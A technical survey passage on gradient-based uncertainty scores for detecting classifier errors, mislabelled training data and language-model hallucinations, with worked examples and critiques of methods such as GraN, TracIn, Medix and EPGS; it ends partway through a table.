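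The GraN paper interprets the 13-point lead over the smoothing baseline as confirmation that gradients matter, but this baseline leaves out output confidence. If smoothing changes the probability of one image's predicted class from 0.99 to 0.98 and another's from 0.51 to 0.50, the change is 0.01 in both cases. GraN's output factor is 0.04 for the first image and 1.0 for the second. That difference is especially useful for finding errors near a class boundary. A better baseline would use the smoothed image's probability for class y directly and give the logistic regression as much freedom as it has in GraN.

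GraN adds at most a few hundred parameters, whereas the Mahalanobis method adds between 158,000 and 455,000. GraN was also faster, taking 0.01 seconds per image on the ResNets and 0.04 on the DenseNets, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 for the Mahalanobis method.

Replacing the logistic regression with a network of two or three layers did not meaningfully improve the results. Lust and Condurache also divided the layers into ten groups and trained the detector on one group at a time. No group was consistently the best, unlike in GradNorm's ImageNet experiment, where the last layer clearly performed best. On some tasks, almost any single group did as well as all the layers together, but on others every group did much worse.

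### Corruptions the detector has not seen

Lust and Condurache trained GraN on the same kind of noise that they used to test it. Lust and Condurache (2023) designed their next method, *GIT*, to detect errors from unfamiliar causes as well, and tested it under stricter conditions. GIT stands for gradients and invariance transformations. An invariance transformation changes the image in a way that should not affect its class.

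GIT applies several transformations instead of one. A Gaussian filter removes noise, a median filter replaces isolated faulty pixels, and a Wiener filter reduces sensor noise and blur. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, removes other unusual details. For each transformed image, GIT computes the gradient with the original prediction as the target, as GraN does. A logistic regression then turns the norms of each layer's gradient into a score, and a second logistic regression combines these scores.

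For the main test, Lust and Condurache trained all detectors only on images altered by FGSM, a simple adversarial attack. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in per cent, for finding errors on images with Gaussian noise.

| Network and data | Mahalanobis | GradNorm | GraN | GIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 71.85 | 63.51 | 72.78 | 94.09 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.09 | 61.52 | 84.48 | 92.15 |
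| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 56.08 | 72.24 | 83.21 | 96.22 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 50.32 | 70.77 | 86.75 | 90.05 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 60.79 | 73.24 | 84.44 | 84.96 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 53.37 | 70.45 | 82.93 | 83.49 |

GraN did worse when the type of noise was unfamiliar. With the ResNet on CIFAR-10, it reached 87.66% when trained on Gaussian noise but only 72.78% when trained on FGSM images. The drop was 9 points for the DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and about 3 points for both networks on CIFAR-100.

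GIT is far ahead of GraN on CIFAR-10 but only half a percentage point ahead on ImageNet. The autoencoder probably accounts for much of this difference. Lust and Condurache left it out on ImageNet because simple autoencoders do not work well on large and varied image collections. With the DenseNet on CIFAR-10, the autoencoder alone gave 93.25%, compared with 83.21% for the Gaussian filter alone and 96.22% for all four transformations together.

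The choice of training examples mattered even more than the transformations. When Lust and Condurache trained GIT only on clean images, its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 61.30%, compared with 96.22% after training on FGSM images and 96.98% after training on all kinds of altered images. Errors on clean test images are the easiest to collect, since every evaluation of a classifier produces them, but Lust and Condurache recommend including at least some examples from each category of disturbance.

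FGSM images are useful for training partly because the attack, like noise, shifts every pixel by a small amount. The test used Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which the filters are designed to remove. Lust and Condurache did not test blur, fog or snow, so the results do not show whether GIT detects errors from those causes. GIT's results on images from other datasets were mixed. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, GIT separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 73.87%, while GradNorm reached 84.75%.

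An experiment with object detection gives clearer evidence that gradients contain information the output does not. Lust and Condurache trained a detector on KITTI's street scenes and used different uncertainty estimates to decide how much to trust each box. They trained GIT only on clean images and then added noise. The table shows the mean average precision, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

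| Source of the confidence estimate | Clean images | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own output | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Output after Gaussian filter | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gradients without filter | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| Gradients after Gaussian filter | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Gradients after Gaussian and median filters | 0.50 | 0.28 |

On noisy images, filtering alone and gradients alone each improved only slightly on the detector's own output. Together they doubled the detector's precision and outperformed the ensemble. The best result on noisy images was still well below that of the detector's own output on clean images. A confidence estimate can reorder the detector's proposed boxes but cannot recover objects hidden by noise.

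### Ink on skin and machine parts

Artificial noise covers the whole image, whereas a real artefact often covers only a small part. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared 40 detection methods, including GradNorm, on such artefacts in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They cite an unrelated training method of the same name, but they group GradNorm with detectors that use a network's output or final features, which fits the score by Huang and colleagues.

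The medical test used networks trained to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant from photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. The detectors then had to recognise photographs that contained ink or charts. These artefacts matter because purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points and black ink by about 9.

Most methods detected red ink, which resembles the colour of the lesions, better than green, purple or black ink. The numbers that Anthony and colleagues report for a ResNet-18 imply an AUROC for GradNorm of about 76% on red ink and 72% on the other colours. The AUROC of KNN, a distance-based score, dropped from about 86% to 70%. GradNorm was thus less accurate than KNN on red ink but more consistent across colours.

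A second test used photographs of pills and metal nuts, with ink as a defect the network had not learned. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for ink similar or dissimilar in colour to the object.

| Score | Pills, similar | Pills, dissimilar | Nuts, similar | Nuts, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 78.46 | 78.33 | 58.75 | 45.34 |
| GradNorm | 80.13 | 79.07 | 60.34 | 59.83 |
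| KNN | 93.33 | 86.15 | 71.02 | 36.93 |

GradNorm beats the highest probability by 1 to 2 points in three columns and by 14 points in the last. But the test contained only 18 pills and 16 nuts with ink, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Anthony and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings, which a user could not choose without knowing the artefact in advance.

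GradNorm's performance also depended on how the classifier was trained. When Anthony and colleagues made small random changes to the brightness, contrast and colour saturation of the training images, the classifier's accuracy on normal images stayed almost the same, but GradNorm's AUROC fell by 13 points to 62.8% on red ink and by only 1 point on the other colours. Larger changes gave an AUROC of 69.1% on red ink and 75.6% on the other colours, so red ink was now harder to detect than the others.

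## Finding corrupted examples in training data

Every training example comes with a label, so computing its gradient doesn't require an artificial target. But the label may be wrong. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides, 2025) cites estimates that 8% to 20% of the labels in real-world datasets are corrupted. Several methods flag examples with unusually large gradients as possibly mislabeled.

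### Conflict between the label and the network

Suppose a network assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.08 for cat and 0.02 for horse, and the feature vector $h$ has an L1 norm of 10. The last-layer gradient norm, with the given label $y$ as the target, is $2(1-p_y)\|h\|_1$. This is 2.0 if the label is "dog" and 18.4 if it is "cat".

The large gradient shows that the network's prediction conflicts with the label, but not that the network lacks knowledge. If the photograph does show a dog, the prediction is right and the network has little epistemic uncertainty about it. Training on more photographs of dogs would lower the predicted probability of cat further and push the norm towards 20, whereas epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data. A network that had not been trained on this breed might also have a large gradient, but on the correct label.

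The conflict can disappear during training. If the network memorises the wrong label and gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, the norm falls to 2 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.4. The mislabelled photograph then has a smaller gradient than the correctly labelled one had before, so most methods compute gradients early in training or combine several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training.

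The loss $-\log p_y$ changes in the same way. It is 0.11 for "dog", 2.53 for "cat" and 0.02 once the network has memorised "cat". The L1 norm of the last-layer gradient depends only on the loss and the length of h, so the loss is the natural baseline for these methods.

### Self-influence

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a model would change if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining without each example in turn would be far too slow, so they approximate the result with a single step based on the Hessian H of the average training loss. With n training examples, removing an example raises its own loss by about

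$$\frac{1}{n}\; g^{\top} H^{-1} g, \qquad g = \nabla_\theta L(x,y)$$

Apart from the constant, this is the example's self-influence. It is large if training without the example would make the model assign its label a much lower probability, as one would expect when the label is wrong.

The self-influence formula has the same form as the delta method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty, $g^{\top}\Sigma g$, with $H^{-1}/n$ as the covariance, except that $g$ is the gradient of the loss instead of a probability. Since $\nabla L = -\nabla p_y / p_y$, self-influence equals the estimated variance of the label's probability divided by $p_y^2$. For the same variance, a label with a probability of 0.08 scores about 127 times as high as one with a probability of 0.90. Self-influence therefore depends on both epistemic uncertainty and how improbable the label is under the model.

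Koh and Liang tested the approximation with a logistic regression on MNIST digits. The predicted changes in the loss on a test digit closely matched the changes they measured after removing examples and retraining. But the theory assumes that training has reached the minimum of a strictly convex loss, which is not true of deep networks. Myrtakis and colleagues list further objections from other researchers, including the computation needed for the inverse Hessian and "influence fading". In influence fading, examples that mattered a great deal during training appear unimportant at the end, as they would if the network had memorised them.

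### TracIn

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoid both problems by following the training process. If a training step of size η uses example z, it lowers the loss on another example z′ by about $\eta\,\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z')$. Their method, TracIn, adds up these reductions over training. Its practical version uses only k saved checkpoints:

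$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(\theta_i, z)\cdot \nabla L(\theta_i, z')$$

For self-influence, z and z′ are the same example, and each term becomes the squared gradient norm multiplied by the step size. Suppose two photographs have the following gradient norms at three checkpoints with equal step sizes:

| Photograph | Early | Middle | End | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
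| Dog labelled "cat" | 18 | 10 | 0.4 | 424 |
| Dog labelled "dog" | 6 | 2 | 0.5 | 40 |

At the last checkpoint alone, the correct label looks slightly more suspicious. The sum ranks the two photographs correctly.

To test this, Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 to the most probable wrong class according to a network trained on the correct labels. They then trained a ResNet-56 on the altered data. It fitted 99.6% of the training labels, so it must have memorised nearly all the wrong ones, and its test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. When they ranked the training examples by self-influence, the top 20% contained over 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions and another older method.

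A person checking this top 20% would look at 10,000 images and find just over 4,000 errors, so most of the flagged images would have correct labels.

An early checkpoint ranked more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top, and a later one ranked more mislabelled trucks there, probably because the network learns classes at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the influence estimates less accurate, but on MNIST, Garima and colleagues found only a small loss in detection compared with tracking every step.

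The CIFAR-10 experiment used only the last layer's gradient. Self-influence at each checkpoint is then $\|p-y\|_2^2\,\|h\|_2^2$, where y is 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. The experiment compared this method only with other influence methods. Ranking the same images by their average loss over the same checkpoints would have tested whether the gradient helped.

### GraNd and the error norm

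Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, came closer to such a test, although their main aim was to find training examples that a network can do without. Their GraNd score is the expected gradient norm at training step t:

$$\mathrm{GraNd}_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta L(x,y)\|_2$$

The expectation is over random starts, and they approximated it with ten training runs. They also proposed a simpler score, EL2N, which replaces the gradient with the output error $\|p-y\|_2$. For the photograph of the dog, this error is 0.13 with the label "dog" and 1.29 with the label "cat".

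EL2N was the better of the two for choosing which examples to remove. Paul and colleagues used EL2N scores from a few epochs (passes through the training data) to discard half of CIFAR-10 without lowering test accuracy. The rest of the gradient, which depends on the Jacobian, therefore added nothing useful for this purpose.

To study label noise, "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" ranked the CIFAR-10 training examples by their EL2N scores after ten epochs and trained new networks on different 40% slices of the ranking. Slices with higher scores gave higher accuracy, but the best slice left out about 500 of the highest-scoring examples. With 10% of the labels randomised, the best slice left out more of the top examples. This suggests that wrong labels collect at the top of the ranking, but the experiment did not measure what share of them the score finds.

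The published version of the paper also claimed that GraNd works before any training. In *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, Kirsch (2023) could not reproduce this result and traced it to a software bug. Paul and colleagues withdrew the claim. An untrained network has learned nothing about the classes, so its gradients cannot indicate whether a label is wrong.

### Variance of gradients

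Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients*, measure how much an example's gradient changes during training instead of how large it is. Their score, VoG, uses the derivative of one class's logit with respect to each pixel, not with respect to the parameters. If $S_{t,i}$ is this derivative for pixel i at checkpoint t, and $\bar S_i$ is its average over K checkpoints, the score for an image with N pixels is, up to a constant factor,

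$$\mathrm{VoG}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\left(S_{t,i}-\bar S_i\right)^2$$

They then standardise it within each class, because some classes have more variable gradients than others.

Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the training labels and trained a network until it fitted all of them. On CIFAR-10, the average VoG was 0.85 for examples with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the rest. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but with 50,000 examples even a very small difference would be. The standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, so the two groups overlap heavily. If both distributions were normal, the AUROC would be only about 60%. The same calculation gives 63% for CIFAR-100.

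The meaning of the score also depends on when one computes it. Test images with high VoG had lower error rates than those with low VoG in the first three epochs, but higher error rates in the last three.

### Newer tests

TracIn is still competitive on simple label noise. *f-INE* (2025) randomly mislabelled 20% of MNIST, and its new method beat TracIn by only 0.05%. Its lead was 3.83% over influence functions and 13.85% over TRAK, a more recent method for tracing predictions back to training data.

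Myrtakis and colleagues tested last-layer TracIn on harder cases, using three image collections and three tables of numerical data. They flagged as many examples as they had corrupted, so their F1 score equals the share of flagged examples that were corrupted. Self-influence was the best of four scores at finding labels changed at random, but it did worse when few labels were wrong and when the errors affected only one class.

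Part of the drop at low noise occurs because the F1 score depends on the share of wrong labels. A random ranking would have an F1 score of 0.30 if 30% of the labels were wrong and 0.01 if 1% were.

Errors confined to one class may be harder to find. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that randomly mislabelled examples have high self-influence because they have little in common, so reducing the loss on each one depends on training on that example itself. If many photographs of dogs are labelled "cat", however, the network can learn from some of them to predict that label for the others, so it can reduce their loss without memorising individual photographs.

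No score reliably found corrupted or foreign images. In one test, Myrtakis and colleagues added images of one type of clothing to the MNIST digits and labelled them all as one randomly chosen digit. The network learned to classify them with 100% accuracy, so these images probably caused little conflict after the first few steps. In another test, they changed the brightness of some images or added stripes but kept the correct labels, so the prediction of a network that still recognised the digit would match the label.

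These newer tests compare influence methods only with each other, so they do not show whether gradients find more errors than the loss does. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) prefers self-influence to the size of the loss because self-influence has a better theoretical foundation. That does not guarantee a better ranking, and the simpler output error performed better in Paul and colleagues' pruning experiments.

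### Wrong labels and unusual examples

A correctly labelled but unusual example can produce a gradient about as large as a mislabelled one does. Suppose the network gives a hairless dog probabilities of 0.20 for dog, 0.70 for cat and 0.10 for horse, and h again has a norm of 10. With the correct label, the gradient norm is 16.0, close to the 18.4 for the ordinary dog labelled "cat".

Paul and colleagues found both mislabelled and unusual examples at the top of their ranking. The unusual ones included objects on odd backgrounds or at odd angles, and untypical members of a class. Removing the unusual examples can do harm. Paul and colleagues cite theoretical work by Feldman, who showed that a network may have to memorise the only example of a rare group to classify other members of that group correctly.

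The confusion can be serious with medical images. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) deliberately changed some training labels, then searched for the ten training images that contributed most to an error on a test image. All ten had changed labels on MNIST, but only three did on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, where the ten included scans with odd patterns or artefacts.

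Early checkpoints help with memorisation, but they don't help distinguish rare examples from mislabelled ones. When Myrtakis and colleagues made one class rare in tabular data, self-influence from the first epoch flagged all of the rare examples in one dataset, although their labels were correct. Self-influence summed over all epochs flagged almost none of them. The sum might therefore be better for removing wrong labels without losing rare examples, at least on data like these.

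The direction of the gradient contains information that its size does not. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) describes methods that compare each training example with a reference set of examples. They assume that the gradient of a wrong label is not only large but also points away from the gradients of normal examples. At the last layer, the dot product of two gradients is

$$\nabla L(z)\cdot\nabla L(z') = \big[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\big]\,(h\cdot h')$$

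The reference here is an ordinary, correctly labelled dog, with p′ − y′ = (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). For the dog labelled "cat", p − y is (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), and the product in square brackets is −0.16. For the hairless dog, the product is +0.14. If both dogs share some features with the reference, so that h · h′ is positive, training on the mislabelled dog raises the loss on the reference, while training on the hairless dog lowers it. The sign of the product therefore distinguishes the two examples, even though their gradient norms are nearly the same.

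This only works if the reference set has correct labels and contains similar examples. If nothing in it resembles the hairless dog, h · h′ is close to zero and the sign means little. Myrtakis and colleagues compared four methods and found that adding up the scores over a reference set gave the worst results, because positive and negative values cancel. Self-influence, which needs no reference set, did better than the three methods that used one. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) reports better detection with a clean reference set after moving the network to a region where the loss on that set changes little with the parameters.

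Averaging scores over several training runs also helps, because it reduces the effect of each network's random start. Paul and colleagues found that scores from a single network worked less well than averaged ones. They also suggest choosing how many top-ranked examples to leave out by measuring accuracy on a separate validation set. Garima and colleagues assume a person will check the ranking, which is the safest way to avoid deleting rare examples.

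### Medix

In *Medix*, Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025) look for unfamiliar images rather than wrong labels. Their method starts with a labelled set of familiar images and an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones, such as the images a deployed classifier receives. It tries to pick out the unfamiliar images and then uses them to train a detector.

Medix first trains a classifier on the labelled images and averages their gradients. For the unlabelled images, it computes gradients with the predicted class as the target, and takes the median of each gradient entry over all these images. Abbas and colleagues observed that this median moves away from the labelled average as they add unfamiliar images to the mixture. The algorithm therefore works backwards:

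1. For each unlabelled image, calculate how much closer the median would be to the labelled average without that image.
2. Remove the k images with the largest effect and mark them as unfamiliar.
3. Repeat until removing images makes almost no difference, or until a maximum number of rounds.

Extreme values have little effect on a median. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3. Removing either the 100 or the 4 lowers the median to 2.5. Within each round, an image's effect therefore depends only on which side of the median its gradient entries lie, not on how far they are from it. Medix uses gradients but does not treat a large gradient as a sign of missing knowledge.

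Abbas and colleagues also prove limits on the filter's errors. Let π be the share of unfamiliar images in a mixture of m images. With probability at least 1 − δ, and if m is large enough, the share of familiar images that the filter wrongly discards is at most

$$\frac{2}{(1-\pi)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The proof applies to an ideal filter that finds the best possible subset and is given the number of familiar images to keep. The actual algorithm only approximates this filter.

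Even for the ideal filter, the guarantee is very weak. Suppose 20 of 100 images are unfamiliar, so the filter keeps 80. At worst, it keeps all 20 unfamiliar images and discards 20 of the 80 familiar ones, or 25%. The last term of the bound, 0.2/0.8, is also 25%, so the bound holds for any filter that keeps the right number of images. Discarding 20 images at random would lose 20% of the familiar ones on average. In the main experiments π is 0.5, which makes the last term 100%.

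A separate bound limits the share of unfamiliar images that the filter keeps, but this bound is always at least $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$. The theorem covers values of $\pi$ up to 0.5, and in that range random selection keeps an average share of $1-\pi$, which is no larger than the bound. The bound therefore doesn't show that Medix filters better than random selection, and the case for Medix has to rest on its experiments.

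In these experiments, half of each mixture came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and half from another collection. The table gives the FPR95 in per cent. The confidence filter uses the highest predicted probability instead of the median step and marks images with low values as unfamiliar. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be less confident on additional data, and WOODS is an earlier method designed for unlabelled mixtures.

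| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Confidence filter | Outlier Exposure | WOODS | Medix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 24.18 | 1.13 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 52.62 | 7.75 | 6.21 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 35.43 | 2.86 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 55.54 | 22.86 | 9.95 | 8.02 |

Medix performs far better than the confidence filter, and Abbas and colleagues attribute this to more precise filtering. But Outlier Exposure, which does not filter its additional data, also beats the confidence filter by a wide margin. The confidence filter was therefore a weak baseline, and a better-chosen threshold might have narrowed the gap. Abbas and colleagues support their explanation with a 12.5% error rate for Medix's filter, but they measured it on artificial points in a plane, not on images.

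They also chose k and the stopping threshold to get the best detection results, which a user without labelled unfamiliar images could not do. Lowering k from 20,000 to 10,000 raised the FPR95 on house numbers from 0.16% to 0.68%, so the exact value of k matters little in that case.

The near-perfect results depend on using the same kind of unfamiliar image in training and testing. When Abbas and colleagues used a collection of random images in the mixture and tested on house numbers, Medix's FPR95 was 41.29%, still much lower than the 69.41% for WOODS, but their AUROCs were almost equal, at 87.25% and 86.76%. On ImageNet, with textures as the unfamiliar data, WOODS was slightly better, with an FPR95 of 5.43% against 7.53% for Medix.

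## Gradient uncertainty in language models

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so a gradient score for classifiers can also measure the uncertainty of a single token. But users want to know whether the whole answer is right. Models often produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation encourage hallucinations by rewarding guesses over admissions of uncertainty.

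### From one token to a whole answer

For a single token, Grünefeld and colleagues use the squared gradient norm of its probability, which follows from the delta method if all parameters are equally uncertain and uncorrelated. Applying this to the probability of a whole answer is impractical, because that probability is a product that shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and an answer of fifty tokens has one of 0.005. They therefore use the average probability of the T tokens:

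$$\bar p = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The gradient of this average is the average of the token gradients $g_t$, so a single backward pass is enough to compute the score:

$$\|\bar g\|^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \|g_t\|^2 + \sum_{t\neq s} g_t\cdot g_s\Big)$$

The cross-terms $g_t\cdot g_s$ are positive when the same parameter changes raise the probabilities of both tokens. Suppose a model with two parameters gives a two-token answer, and the first token's gradient is (0.2, 0.1).

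| Gradient of the second token | Average of the squared norms | Sequence score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.1), same direction | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| (0.1, −0.2), at a right angle | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| (−0.2, −0.1), opposite direction | 0.050 | 0 |

In the last row, any small parameter change that raises one token's probability lowers the other's by the same amount. The average stays the same, so the score is zero, even though both tokens' probabilities could differ between plausible networks.

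Grünefeld and colleagues write that the two approaches coincide when the cross-terms are negligible, but they still differ by a factor of 1/T, as the middle row shows. Without cross-terms, a ten-token answer would get a fifth of the score of a two-token answer whose tokens are equally sensitive. The length of an answer can therefore affect its rank.

The aleatoric estimate, the average of $p_t(1-p_t)$ over the tokens, is a form of output confidence.

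### Predicting wrong answers

Grünefeld and colleagues tested these scores on four language models (OLMo 1B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B and Phi-4) using questions from two benchmarks. TriviaQA questions have one clear answer, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. TruthfulQA questions are about common misconceptions. For example, one question is what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds, for which the popular answer is false and several true answers are acceptable.

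Grünefeld and colleagues used a language model to check whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. For each score, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts correctness and measured its AUROC over 300 bootstrap runs, which repeat the test on randomly resampled data. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models in per cent, with standard deviations. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers differ in meaning, and naive entropy measures how much they differ without grouping those that mean the same.

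| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 69 ± 6 | 55 ± 6 |
| Semantic entropy | 55 ± 3 | 54 ± 8 |
| Naive entropy | 52 ± 4 | 51 ± 8 |
| Aleatoric | 60 ± 4 | 60 ± 9 |
| Epistemic (gradient) | 52 ± 7 | 55 ± 7 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric | 61 ± 5 | 63 ± 8 |

On TriviaQA, asking the model about its own answer works best, and the gradient alone is close to chance. The paper's abstract describes the combined score as near chance there, but that is true only of the epistemic score. On TruthfulQA, the combined score is best but still weak, at 63%.

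Most of the combined score's performance comes from the aleatoric part. On TruthfulQA, the gradient adds 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 5.4. On TriviaQA, it adds 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant. The gradient's effect on TruthfulQA depends on the model. It raises the AUROC from 59% to 69% for Phi-4 and from 51% to 57% for OLMo, but lowers it from 61% to 58% for Llama 2 and from 69% to 68% for Llama 3.2.

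The gradient's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer to compute, which is 46 to 107 times faster than the entropy methods and P(True), which sample five or ten extra answers. But the aleatoric score did better than the gradient on both benchmarks and doesn't need a backward pass. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that the results vary too much between models and runs to rely on the scores for individual answers.

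### Why a wrong answer can have a small gradient

Suppose a model's training text contains the same wrong birth year for a poet thousands of times. Every plausible parameter setting then gives that year a high probability, so epistemic uncertainty is low, and more text with the same mistake would lower it further. The gradient is also small because the probability is close to 1.

A correct answer can have a larger gradient. If "Nothing happens" and "They pass through you" are both good answers to the question about watermelon seeds, the model may give the first word of each a probability near 0.5. These probabilities are then very sensitive to the parameters, even though either word leads to a correct answer.

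A guess is in principle easier to detect than a falsehood the model has learned. If the poet's birth year hardly appears in the training text, plausible networks should favour different years, and their disagreement should show up in the score. How well a gradient score finds wrong answers therefore depends on what proportion of them are guesses rather than learned falsehoods.

*Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) treats high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of hallucination when the answer looks confident. This sign can be valid even if many hallucinations have low epistemic uncertainty, but a detector based on it would miss those.

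Grünefeld and colleagues take the result on TriviaQA as evidence that factual errors can occur without disagreement among parameter settings. The result could also mean that the squared gradient norm measures this disagreement poorly in large models. Their tests against sampled posteriors used much smaller networks, so those tests cannot rule this out.

*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) gives another reason to expect a weak signal. It argues that if the posterior is concentrated around one parameter setting, the random choice of tokens causes far more variation in a model's internal activations than uncertainty about the parameters does.

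### No common threshold

Grünefeld and colleagues checked whether a classifier trained on some models would work on another by fitting the logistic regression to the gradient scores of three models and testing it on the fourth. The average AUROC was 48% on TruthfulQA and 44% on TriviaQA. Dividing the scores by the squared norm of each model's parameters, to correct for differences in scale, gave 46% on both.

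A badly placed threshold cannot explain this, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. With a single score as its input, the regression can only keep the ranking of the answers or reverse it. On TriviaQA, it appears to have reversed the ranking for three of the four models. AUROC fell from 60% to 40% for Llama 2, from 55% to 45% for OLMo and from 51% to 49% for Llama 3.2 when the regression learned from the other models' answers instead of the model's own.

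One possible reason is that large gradients indicate errors in some models and correct answers in others. Another is that pooling the models distorted the regression. If a model with larger gradients also answers more questions correctly, large gradients will be associated with correct answers in the pooled data. Either way, users need labelled answers from their own model to determine whether large gradients indicate errors or correct answers, and to set the threshold.

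Adding the aleatoric score did not solve the problem. It raised Phi-4's AUROC to 61% on both benchmarks, but Llama 3.2's fell to 33% on TruthfulQA and 35% on TriviaQA.

*CrossHallu* (2026), which compares hallucination signals across languages and subjects, also found that gradient features separate right from wrong answers much better in some models than in others. The largest gradient value varied in this way in its test on an Arabic version of TruthfulQA.

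### Adding noise to find confident errors

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, focus on what they call stubborn hallucinations, errors that a model repeats with high confidence. Their hypothesis is that a fact learned from many contexts should survive small changes to the parameters, while a memorised error should be fragile. Their method, EPGS, tests this by adding noise to the question:

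1. The model answers the question, and the method treats its answer as the correct label.
2. The loss covers only the name at the centre of the answer, such as the director's name when the question asks who made a film.
3. The method computes the gradient g for the last transformer block, the last of the repeated units that make up the model.
4. It adds random noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens) and computes a second gradient g′.

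The score is

$$S = \|g\|_2\,\big(1-\cos(g,g')\big)$$

where cos is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a gradient of length 2, the score is 0.1 if the cosine is 0.95 and 1.2 if it is 0.4.

Liew and colleagues isolated confident answers by sampling five answers to each question and keeping only the questions where all five agreed in meaning. SQuAD contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and Natural Questions contains real search queries. The table gives the AUROC in per cent on these subsets, with the best of six other methods for comparison.

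| Model | Questions | Best other method | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA | 68.73 | 69.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | SQuAD | 62.22 | 73.73 |
| Llama 2 7B | Natural Questions | 67.53 | 70.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 69.45 | 71.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | SQuAD | 66.37 | 78.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Natural Questions | 76.06 | 76.56 |

EPGS has a large lead on SQuAD and a small one elsewhere. In the last row, a version of semantic entropy scores 76.06%. It should score close to chance if all five answers to every question agree, so the filter must have left some disagreement in the data.

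The method's theory contradicts its formula. The main theorem assumes that the gradient g is zero for the original question, which would make the score zero for every answer. Liew and colleagues nevertheless expect g to be large for stubborn errors. Their measurements support the method better than the theorem does. The score had a correlation of 0.855 with the largest curvature of the loss, and this curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for stubborn errors as for facts.

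The choice of layer made a large difference for Llama 2. On the full datasets, gradients from the output layer gave an AUROC of 51% on SQuAD and 49% on Natural Questions, while those from the last transformer block gave 69% and 70%. This is the opposite of GradNorm's result on ImageNet, where the last layer worked best. Liew and colleagues attribute the output layer's failure to probabilities close to 1, but these shrink the gradients in every layer, so they cannot fully explain the gap.

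For Llama 2 on SQuAD, the AUROC rose from 69.24% at the default noise level to 79.79% with ten times as much noise, although Liew and colleagues describe the results as stable, with less than 2% variation across noise levels. They acknowledge that the method may flag rare facts, which a model may have memorised from only a few examples.

### Using the direction of the gradient

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the direction of the gradient, not its size. It puts a fixed response such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately" after each question, in place of the model's own answer, and computes the gradient of that response's loss in every layer.

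They average these gradients over questions the model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. For a new question, they measure how closely each layer's gradient aligns with these averages. A small classifier, trained on labelled answers, turns the similarities into a prediction.

Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs on TriviaQA, in per cent.

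| Method | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | 73 | 79 |
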